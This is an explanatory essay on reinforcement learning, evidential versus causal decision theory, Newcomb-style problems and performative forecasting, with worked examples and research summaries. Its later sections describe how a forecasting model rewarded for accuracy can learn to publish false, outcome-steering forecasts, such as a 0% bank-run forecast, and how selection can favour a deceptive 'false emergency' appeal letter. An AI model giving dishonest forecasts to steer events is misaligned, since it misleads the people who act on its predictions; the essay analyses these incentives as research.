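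The starting model solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one step. Repeatedly training the model to imitate successes improved results faster than reinforcement learning at first, but the results then levelled off.

The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the basic method, with 16 attempts at each. The starting model rarely solved them even with 1,024 attempts. In seven of nine cases, the trained model also correctly applied a shortcut it had never seen or needed in training.

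Training can reach a solution that the model never samples if the model learns the parts on easier problems. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. The probability of getting all ten right is then one in ten billion. If training on easier problems raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the full solution succeeds 35% of the time. In the letter-replacement experiment, more than half of the training problems were short enough for the basic method.

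Without easier problems, training can stall. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that GRPO compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. The researchers therefore used a stronger model's solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of the trained model's ability, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5.

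The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on what the model learned beforehand. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it slightly lowered pass@32 in a model that had already been trained on correct solutions to the same questions, but raised it in a model that had only been pretrained. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models did best when earlier examples had taught them two ways of solving a problem, because reinforcement learning could then select the one that suited each problem. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent's best result in two attempts beat its base model's best in sixteen. This suggests that the agent gained new abilities, although sixteen attempts are too few to show what the base model could do with many more.

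The word "sharpening" can also mislead, because it can suggest that reinforcement learning only makes likely texts more likely. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether doing only that would improve a base model, by raising the probability of each text to the fourth power and rescaling. In the letters example, this would leave short and long letters equally common and practically eliminate the false emergency, whatever their success rates. On 120 competition problems, the rescaling gave no consistent improvement, while reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

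Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Making the base model start with the word "Alright" recovered 35% alone. With 256 attempts, the two models combined solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Much of what reinforcement learning added was a small number of token choices, and the base model could continue from them without further training.

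### Rare for different reasons

A strategy may be rare because people haven't thought of it, like AlphaGo's 37th move, or because they have thought of it and consider it wrong, like the false emergency. We can't tell which from the base probability. Suppose one letter in a thousand truthfully names the village well that the reader's money would repair, and such letters also succeed 90% of the time. If they replaced the false emergency in the example, they would take over in the same nine rounds, and a KL penalty or a quantilizer would hold them back just as much.

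In the letter-replacement experiment, the researchers could separate the two kinds of novelty by checking every step against the rules. Some shortcuts were valid combinations of rules, while others broke the rules but could still appear in answers that ended on the right letter and earned the reward. Reinforcement learning produced mostly valid shortcuts, while imitating successes produced many invalid ones.

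Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's use of failed attempts. GRPO makes a step less likely if it is more common in failures than in successes, whereas imitation copies every step of a successful answer, including the bad ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a step that is more common in failures is also less common in successes than in all attempts, so exact imitation of the successes would make it rarer too. The difference probably comes from how well each method works with limited data.

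A charity has no rulebook for which letters are acceptable, but it can measure more than the first gift. Suppose it counts a letter as a success only if the donor is still giving a year later, which happens with 5% of false emergencies, 30% of long letters and 60% of letters about the well. Each round of imitation would then double the odds of a letter about the well against a long one, and cut the odds of a false emergency against a long one to a sixth.

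## Which decision theory each procedure follows

The difference between the charities' record and the model's trials resembles one that philosophers have debated for more than half a century, between evidential and causal decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best expected result given that one performs it, while causal decision theory recommends the act with the best expected effect. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, defines both with the tools of causal inference. An evidential agent picks the act a with the highest E(U | a), and a causal agent picks the one with the highest E(U | do(a)), where U is the utility, or value, of the outcome and E is an average weighted by probability.

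If a gift counts as 1 and no gift as 0, these averages are the two kinds of success rate. In the record, the success rate is 0.55 for short letters and 0.25 for long ones, so an evidential agent who relied on it would send a short letter. The causal success rates are 0.35 for short letters and 0.45 for long ones, so a causal agent who used them would send a long letter.

Causal theorists reached the back-door calculation by their own route. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives David Lewis's formula of 1981:

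expected utility of A = Σ P(K) × U(K and A), summed over the dependency hypotheses K.

A dependency hypothesis is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on its acts. The letters example has two, one for a well-known charity and one for an unknown one. Lewis weights each hypothesis K by its unconditional probability, P(K), whereas an evidential agent would use P(K | A), its probability given the act A.

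### Maximising and sampling

A model that samples from P(action | success) follows neither evidential nor causal decision theory, although it resembles an evidential agent in relying on conditional probabilities from a record. An evidential agent always takes the action with the highest P(success | action), whereas the sampler chooses each action in proportion to its share of the successes. A model that imitates its own successes once also follows neither theory.

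| | Success rates from the record | Success rates from the model's trials |
|---|---|---|
| Sample by share of successes | 69% short letters | 44% short letters |
| Always take the highest rate | 100% short (evidential) | 0% short (causal) |

Stronger selection moves a model from the upper row to the lower one but never from one column to the other. With the record's figures, it reduces the chance of a gift from 38.1% when the model samples to 35% when it always sends the short letter.

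The two rules can even favor different actions, because the sampler's choice also depends on how common each action was. In the earlier example, players rarely chose an option that succeeded 99% of the time. The sampler picked that option half the time, while an evidential agent would always pick it.

The record's figures are not always the right ones for an evidential agent, though. They suit a director who doesn't know how famous her charity is and expects to choose as other directors do, because her preference for a short letter then suggests that the charity is famous. A model that has no information about its client, and whose predictions reflect that, gets no evidence about the client from its own choice. For that model, E(U | a) equals E(U | do(a)), so evidential theory also recommends the long letter. The self-deluded player of the prize-and-frog game was not a good evidential agent,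 because it forecast its own results badly.

### The smoking lesion

The standard example of a confounded choice is the smoking lesion. In most versions, a genetic lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself doesn't cause cancer.

Suppose half of all people have the lesion. Of those who do, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer. Of those who don't, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Smoking adds 10 units of pleasure and cancer subtracts 100. Smokers have the lesion 80% of the time, so their cancer rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. The same calculation gives 18% for non-smokers.

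| | Smoke | Don't smoke | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 10 − 42 = −32 | −18 | Don't smoke |
| Causal | 10 − 30 = −20 | −30 | Smoke |

The causal row uses a cancer rate of 30% for both acts, because giving up smoking doesn't remove a lesion.

Sjölander proposes judging a decision theory by what would happen if a policy-maker got the whole population to follow it. If everyone in this example followed evidential theory, nobody would smoke, 30% would still get cancer, and the average utility would be −30. They would choose not to smoke because today's non-smokers average −18, but most of today's non-smokers don't have the lesion. If everyone followed causal theory, the average would be −20. Sjölander proves that causal theory never does worse than evidential theory by this measure, provided that people have correct beliefs about the population and the theory they follow affects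 their utility only through their acts.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left the box empty otherwise.

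Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. The evidential values are

- one-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000;
- two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000.

A causal agent reasons that the million is either there or not. If p is the probability that it is there, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both boxes.

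With these prizes, evidential theory recommends one-boxing as soon as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, which is barely better than chance. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) describes versions that somebody could stage today using ordinary statistical patterns in people's choices, and argues that two-boxing is plainly right in these cases.

### The tickle defence

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that an agent following evidential decision theory would make the choice that causal decision theory recommends. Philosophers call this the tickle defence because the hidden cause, such as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, is supposed to produce something the agent can feel.

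1. Smoking and cancer go together only because the lesion causes both.
2. The lesion affects the decision to smoke only through the agent's beliefs and desires, for example by producing a craving.
3. The agent knows its own beliefs and desires before it decides.
4. Given what the agent already knows, the decision itself therefore adds no evidence about the lesion.
5. The probability of cancer is then the same whether or not the agent smokes, so evidential theory recommends the more pleasant act.

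Suppose that everyone with the lesion has a craving and nobody else does. Among people with the craving, the cancer rate is 50% for smokers and non-smokers alike, so smoking has an expected value of −40 and abstaining −50. Among people without the craving, the values are 0 and −10, so the evidential agent smokes in both cases.

Conditioning on the craving removes the confounding, just as telling the model whether its client is famous does. Even when the confounder is hidden, conditioning on the agent's own inclination can block the back-door path. Bareinboim and colleagues define a "counterfactual policy" that takes as input the action the agent was naturally inclined to choose.

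In the letters example, the model could look at the letter the charity was about to send. Of the charities with short drafts, 90% are well known. Leaving a short draft alone succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 55% of the time, which is the rate in the record. Replacing it with a long letter succeeds 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 65% of the time. For a charity with a long draft, a short letter would succeed 15% of the time and a long one 25%.

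Critics have attacked the premises about self-knowledge. Lewis objected that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose according to them, and that a theory of rational choice should apply to these agents too. Paul Horwich pointed out that an agent could know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce its choice, in which case it would still learn something from the choice. Howard Sobel added that even where the defence gives the right answer, it does so for the wrong reason.

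Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) revives the defence by modelling deliberation as a process that can gradually break the correlation between act and prediction. Huttegger calls the proposal modest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. Neal defines Newcomb's problem so that the defence doesn't apply. In his version, nothing the participants know, including how their deliberation is going, changes the probability that the predictor is right about either choice.

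### Repeating what worked

A learner can face Newcomb's problem without a theory of choice by trying both options many times and repeating the one that paid more. Psychologists call this procedure the law of effect. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that a learner who follows it makes evidential choices.

The proof is short because the average reward that followed an act in the past estimates E(U | a). In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor foresees each individual choice with 90% accuracy, the learner averages $900,000 when it takes one box and $101,000 when it takes both, so it learns to take one. In an early experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, Mayer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016) gave versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma to standard learning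 algorithms. The algorithms learned the actions with the highest expected utility, and the researchers suggested looking to causal decision theory for situations where that was undesirable.

A model can learn the effects of its actions from its own trials only if no hidden cause influences both its choice and the result. A predictor that foresees individual choices breaks this condition. For instance, if the predictor knows the seed of the model's random number generator, the seed influences both the model's choice and the contents of the box. The seed is then a confounder, so the model's average result for each choice estimates the expected value used in evidential decision theory.

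Yet following the correlation pays here, while in the letters example it loses gifts. No choice of letters changes how many charities are famous, but a learner that settles on one-boxing does change how often the box is full. Sjölander expresses this with a quantity Δ, which is how much likelier the predictor would be to predict two-boxing if people followed causal theory than if they followed evidential theory. Causal theory earns more on average only if

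Δ < small prize / large prize,

which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If the predictor looks only at people's age and education, Δ is zero and causal theory wins. If it can detect how they make decisions, evidential theory almost certainly wins.

### When the environment predicts the policy

A predictor may know a learner's habits without being able to foresee each choice. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Suppose each car chooses at random every morning between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers don't know which. Careful days might have far fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys. But if people learn that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front of them and make the journeys much longer. The random trial would miss this effect because it only measures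 what happens when a car drives carefully for a day without other drivers knowing.

Bell and colleagues model such cases as Newcomblike decision processes, in which rewards and later situations can depend on the policy as well as on the action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing, and the other box always contains 5. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average, and two-boxing earns 10p + 5.

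| Probability of one-boxing | Reward for one-boxing | Reward for two-boxing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, two-boxing earns 5 more. Yet the average reward is 5 + 5p, so the best policy always takes one box.

Imitating successes makes one-boxing less likely, which lowers the reward once the predictor adjusts. If rewards are scaled so that 15 means certain success and p starts at 50%, one-boxing succeeds a third of the time and two-boxing two thirds, so one round of imitation lowers p to 33%. The new policy would earn 8.33 instead of 7.5 against the predictions already made, but it earns 6.67 once the predictor adjusts. Another round lowers p to 17% and the reward to 5.83. Russo's guarantee that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate does not apply here, because it assumes that each action's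 success rate stays the same when the policy changes.

The REINFORCE algorithm makes the same mistake. The average reward rises by 5 for each unit of p, but REINFORCE estimates this slope as 10p − (10p + 5) = −5, because it compares only the two actions' rewards under the current policy. It leaves out the gain of 10 per unit of p from a fuller box.

### What value-based learners can settle on

The main theorem of Bell and colleagues concerns value-based learners, which estimate the future reward of each action in each situation and choose accordingly. It has two assumptions:

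- As training goes on, the learner almost always picks an action whose estimated value is close to the highest.
- If the policy settles down, the estimates become correct for that policy.

A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is among the best available to an agent known to follow that policy. If the learner's policy settles, it must be ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps meeting, because if another action were better, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect that and the policy would change.

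The only ratifiable policy in their Newcomb game is to always two-box, so these learners cannot settle on the best policy. Common algorithms such as Q-learning meet the second assumption if they store a separate value for every action, never stop exploring, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment that responds smoothly to changes in the policy. Exploration matters because a learner that stopped trying two-boxing could one-box forever and never learn that the second box adds 5.

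The theorem doesn't guarantee that learning settles. In a game called Death in Damascus, an agent must choose between two cities, and Death goes to each city with the probability that the agent's policy gives that city. Choosing each city half the time is the only ratifiable policy and the best one. But a learner that picks the action with the higher estimated value, except when it occasionally explores, never gives the two cities equal probability, so it can't settle. Learners whose choice probabilities change gradually with the estimates did reach the best policy in simulations of a similar game, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

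Oesterheld's argument and this theorem are compatible because they describe different learners and predictors.

| The environment predicts | The learner estimates the value of | In Newcomb's problem it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Each act | Acts | One-boxing |
| The policy | Acts | Two-boxing, if it keeps exploring |
| The policy | Whole policies | One-boxing |

A developer could produce the last row by releasing several trained models, waiting for the world to adjust to each one, and keeping the model with the best average result. This would be slow and expensive. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report that an agent built to maximise its worst-case expected reward also found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, though they tested it only on simple problems of this kind.

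The source of the reward also affects which decision theory an agent's choices follow. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that already understands its situation and wants a high score from an overseer. If the overseer sees how much money the agent made and scores that, the agent's choices follow its own decision theory. If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took and scores their expected value, the choices follow the overseer's theory. Similarly, a rater who scored letters by the record's success rates would score short ones higher. Even an agent that reasoned perfectly about causes would then write short letters, because they would cause higher scores.

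### Does the richer agent choose better?

Evidential theorists often ask their opponents, "Why ain'cha rich?", because one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. Causal theorists reply that the game rewards irrationality. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's decisions from doing well because of one's opportunities. A typical one-boxer has $1,001,000 available and leaves $1,000 behind, while a typical two-boxer has $1,000 available and takes all of it. Wells also constructs another problem in which, he argues, the same argument counts against evidential theory.

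This reply also weakens any attempt to settle the dispute by training. A learner does earn more by making a habit of one-boxing, but causal theorists never denied that. DiGiovanni argues more generally that "doing what's worked in the past" is a poorly motivated proxy for the performance we care about.

Evidential theorists have a counterexample to causal theory in Arif Ahmed's bet on the past. The agent must choose between two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2. Bet 1 pays better than Bet 2 whether P is true or false, so Ahmed argues that causal theory must recommend it. But with P defined this way, anyone who takes Bet 1 loses and anyone who takes Bet 2 wins. *ecl potential objections and faq*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that taking Bet 2 arguably makes P true, which would allow a causal agent to take it too.

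Causal decision theory can also recommend one-boxing if the predictor is almost perfect. Neal argues that only a simulation of the participant's thoughts could be that accurate. A participant who might be the simulation has a causal reason to take one box, because the simulation's choice determines whether the real participant finds the million.

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) points out that one-boxing is the best policy to adopt in advance. Many causal theorists accept this, and hold that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. A developer who chooses a model's policy before the predictor examines it causes the prediction, so under both theories the developer should train the model to one-box. The theories differ only on what the model should do once the boxes are full.

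## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

Many developers now train models to forecast events and reward them for accuracy. This reverses Newcomb's problem, in which the environment predicts the agent. An honest probability earns the highest expected reward if the forecast can't affect the event, but a false forecast can score better if people act on it.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and the actual result into a score. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier loss is the usual example. It equals (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

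q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the error in the forecast, which is zero only when p = q. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which forecasters normally can't change. The Brier loss is therefore strictly proper.

The absolute error |p − y| does not reward forecasting the true probability. For an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.42 and a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.30, so the 100% forecast would score better.

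Under a proper scoring rule, strong selection does not make forecasts less honest. A model that writes letters to maximise success always sends the same letter, but a model that always picks the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss reports the true probability given its information.

### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in writing and then gave a probability, and its reward was minus the Brier loss. It went through the questions in chronological order, and only once because a second pass led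 it to memorize the results. Some later runs added about 100,000 machine-generated questions.

The test used 1,265 questions with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and how often the events happened. Lower is better in both columns, and always answering 50% would give a Brier loss of 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier loss | Calibration error |
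|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1, probably a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The combined forecasts beat o1 by a statistically significant margin. The modified GRPO model beat o1 by a similar margin, but that difference was not significant. In a simulation, betting one share on every question using the combined forecasts made a profit of $52 on stakes of $433. Almost all of the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%.

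The standard version of GRPO undid the benefit of a proper score, because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and the model tries forecasts of 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, the forecast of 1 scores 0.01 higher. If it doesn't, the forecast of 0.9 scores 0.19 higher, so 0.9 is better on average. Dividing by the spread makes the two gaps equal, so training pushes the model towards 1 nine times out of ten. Turtel and colleagues found that this version put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, the share was 7.9%, although that model sometimes produced gibberish or switched between English and Chinese.

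Smaller details can matter too. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is minus infinity if that probability was zero, so programmers often set a minimum probability, but *AlphaBet* (2026) points out that the score is then no longer exactly proper. The choice between proper scores seems less important. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), models trained with several different rules all had lower Brier loss and calibration error than the base model on 965 new questions. The models trained on the Brier and logarithmic scores each had the best result on the score used to train them.

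When a question has a free-form answer, the model gives both an answer and the probability that it is right, so in effect it chooses which event to forecast. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model reports c, the expected Brier loss is c(1 − c), so an absurd answer given a probability of 0 would get a perfect score. Adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer changes the expected total to c − c(1 − c) = c², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained models on about 50,000 such questions and got better results from a reward for accuracy plus the Brier score than from the Brier score alone.

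The developers of most early systems collected the news before training, so the models never learned to search. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 Polymarket questions and had it run its own web searches. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it made 2.25 searches per attempt instead of 3.8. On 265 test questions, it cost about 5% as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and practically tied with it, with a Brier loss of 0.254 against 0.256. If the scale is the same as Turtel's, always answering 50% would have scored slightly better than either.

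The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that a model's original training data may already contain the answers to resolved questions. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids this problem by training on questions that are still open and rewarding the model once they resolve. Training on open questions, unlike training on resolved ones, could reward a model for influencing the events it predicts, but only if someone acts on its answers.

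### A forecast that can cause a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast that a bank will suffer a run with probability p. In a run, so many customers withdraw money at once that the bank can't pay them all. Some readers withdraw their money because of the forecast, so suppose the true probability of a run is 0.1 + 0.6p.

The developers could refit the forecast to past outcomes, using many similar banks. If they start by publishing 0%, runs happen 10% of the time. They then publish 10% and the rate rises to 16%, so they publish 16% and it rises to 19.6%. Each round closes 40% of the remaining distance to 25%. The process settles at 25% because 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25.

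They could instead look for the forecast with the lowest expected Brier loss, allowing for its effect on readers. Substituting 0.1 + 0.6p for q in the formula for expected loss gives 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p², which is lowest at p = 0.

| Published forecast | True probability | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0.100 |
| 10% | 16% | 0.004 | 0.134 | 0.138 |
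| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.090 | 0.210 | 0.300 |

The forecast of 0% is false, but publishing it makes runs rarer and therefore easier to predict. The same data can support either a self-consistent forecast or one that steers the outcome, depending on which rule is used. Switching to the logarithmic score wouldn't remove the incentive to publish a false forecast, because the best forecast would then be about 4.7%, while the true probability would be 12.8%.

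In this example, steering happens to protect the bank. If the probability of a run were 0.3 + 0.6p, the lowest loss would come from forecasting a run with certainty, which would raise the probability of a run to 90%. The self-consistent forecast would be 75%. An accuracy score favours predictable events, whether or not they are good.

The training method determines which forecast the model learns. Fitting to recorded outcomes treats those outcomes as fixed, so each update moves the forecast towards the observed rate. Reinforcement learning on published forecasts compares the scores that followed different forecasts, and those scores reflect each forecast's effect on readers. Trials measure this effect correctly, as they did with the letter, but here the developers don't want the model to exploit it. If readers responded only to the newspaper's general habits and not to individual forecasts,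 the trials would miss the effect, as they did with the self-driving cars, and training would lead to a forecast of 25%.

### Stability and optimality

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out a general theory of such predictions in *Performative Prediction* (2020), including two definitions of a good model. To apply these to a single forecast, let L(p, q) be the expected loss of forecast p when the true probability is q, and let f(p) be the true probability once p is public.

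- A forecast p* is performatively stable if p = p* minimises L(p, f(p*)). It is the best forecast for the outcomes that it produces itself.
- A forecast is performatively optimal if it minimises L(p, f(p)). Each alternative counts with the outcomes that it would produce.

In the bank example, a forecast of 25% is stable and a forecast of 0% is optimal. When the bank's forecast is 0%, runs happen 10% of the time. At that rate, a forecast of 10% would have a lower expected loss (0.09 instead of 0.10), but publishing it would raise the rate to 16%. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that stability and optimality do not imply each other in general.

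Whether a stable or an optimal model is preferable depends on what the loss measures. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, object that stable models can be far from optimal, and give methods for finding the optimum directly. Aiming for the optimum makes sense if the loss includes everything the developer cares about. But a reader deciding whether to withdraw money needs the true probability, which the optimal forecast does not give.

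### When does a proper score reward a self-fulfilling forecast?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) treat a forecast p as honest if it equals f(p), what the forecaster believes once p is public. With a strictly proper score, these self-fulfilling forecasts are exactly the stable ones.

They proved that no strictly proper score always rewards self-fulfilling forecasts, even when a forecast has limited influence and only one self-fulfilling forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, an optimal forecast that gives every outcome some probability is almost never self-fulfilling. This is because a small departure from an honest forecast adds almost nothing to the expected loss, so a slight gain in predictability can outweigh it. In the bank example, lowering the forecast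 from 25% to 24% reduces the true probability to 24.4%. The error adds 0.000016 to the expected loss, while the greater predictability subtracts about 0.003.

The size of the lie has a limit. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the error in the optimal forecast is at most

influence × distance of the forecast from 50%,

where influence is the largest change in the true probability per unit change in the forecast. An influence of 0.1 therefore allows an error of at most 5 percentage points. In the bank example the limit is 30 points and the actual error is 10. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, and the average distance between the optimal forecast and the true distribution was 0.10.

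Even an honest forecaster may have several self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from. In their bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. The expected Brier loss is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer a fairly safe bank to one that is very likely to fail.

### Remedies and their costs

For yes-or-no events where the forecast's influence has a known limit, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed scoring rules that bring the optimal forecast as close to an honest one as desired. However, the stakes under these rules vary exponentially with the forecast. An expert might lose millions of dollars for an error near two thirds and a few cents for the same error near one half. A model trained this way might learn very little about probabilities near one half. The researchers proved that every scoring rule this precise has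 the same drawback, and that no proper scoring rule can be this precise when there are three or more outcomes.

Another approach keeps the ordinary score but gives the model no credit for changing the outcome. Refitting to past outcomes does this, and so does an update that treats the outcome probabilities as constants. Prediction markets also settle near a self-fulfilling forecast if every trader is small relative to the market. With these methods, however, the starting point determines which self-fulfilling forecast the model reaches. In the case with three self-fulfilling forecasts, refitting leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60% and to 90% from any above it. A developer who tries many training settings and keeps the one with the best total score may also unknowingly select a model that steers the outcome.

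*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes paying each of two forecasters the difference between their scores. The unpredictability of the event affects both scores equally, so it cancels out. Suppose depositors react to the average of two published forecasts, both 25%. If one forecaster lowers its forecast to 15%, the true probability falls to 22%. Its squared error is then 0.0049 and its rival's is 0.0009, so it loses 0.004 by steering. The paper proves that only this kind of zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence which action people take. In a toy environment, the competition also trained steering out of a model faster than removing the reward for steering did. However, the method needs two forecasters with equally good information, because a better-informed one could gain by steering towards outcomes that its rival understands poorly.

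### Forecasts that depend on a decision

People often want a forecast to help them choose between actions. A charity director might ask how likely a gift is if she sends a short letter, and how likely if she sends a long one. A model trained on the charities' record would rate short letters higher, although long ones work better. Its forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated when directors choose the length themselves.

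A decision market collects conditional forecasts by letting people bet on the result of each option. The organiser then cancels the bets on the options that were not chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that this rule can reward lying even if the traders know the effects of every option. For example, a company will invest in either solar or wind power, depending on which has the higher chance of making a profit according to the market. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar has only a 1/3 chance.

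If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and cancels the bets on solar, so the trader earns nothing for the correction. If the trader also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader earns an expected 2/9 for improving the solar forecast.

Chen and colleagues proved that a market can reward honest forecasts about every option, whatever the final decision, only if every option has some chance of being taken. Otherwise, two traders who disagree only about an option that will never be taken have the same expected score for every forecast, so no scoring method can give both a reason to be honest. If every option does have a chance, the organiser can reward honesty by dividing each score by the chosen option's probability of being taken. The score for an option with a 5% chance is then multiplied by twenty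 when that option is taken, which makes up for the times it isn't.

The organiser must therefore sometimes take an option with a worse market forecast. The chance of doing so can be tiny, but as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out, this makes the payments highly variable and the organiser's worst-case losses large. It suggests forecasting a proxy that people can observe whatever the decision. If a good proxy exists, the organiser can then always take the best-looking option. Chen and colleagues' own alternative is to ask one expert for a recommendation and pay them according to how well it turns out. The organiser then learns which option to take, but not the other options' chances of success.

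### The debate over futarchy

Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets, adopting whichever policies traders expect to raise an agreed measure of welfare. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objects that these markets estimate P(welfare | policy), not P(welfare | do(policy)). *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, an early version of the objection, gives an example in which whether Kim Jong-Un still rules North Korea influences both a US election and the risk of a nuclear attack. The risk of an attack given a candidate's victory is therefore not the risk that electing the candidate would cause.

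Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision doesn't help. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. The organiser will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract on it if it lands heads, and refund contracts on the other coin. If traders will learn which kind of coin B is before the market closes, contracts on B are nearly risk-free. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the contracts pay out. If it always lands tails, buyers get a refund. Traders should therefore pay more for B, even though it is less likely to land heads.

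Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, and traders did bid B far above A. But the prices were correct when the market closed, because by then everyone knew which kind of coin B was.

In his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson attributes the problem to timing, since prices mislead if new information comes out after traders set them but before the decision is made. He proposes letting insiders trade, announcing the moment of decision just beforehand, and running a new market at each possible decision time with "wait" as one of the options.

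Dynomight describes a version in which the wrong prices last until the market closes. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that the truth about B is revealed. A contract on B is then worth about 74 cents to a trader who expects B to stay ahead until the truth is known. Half the time the market closes first, and the organiser flips B, the worse coin. Hanson agrees that the bias exists, but thinks that practical markets can avoid this order of events.

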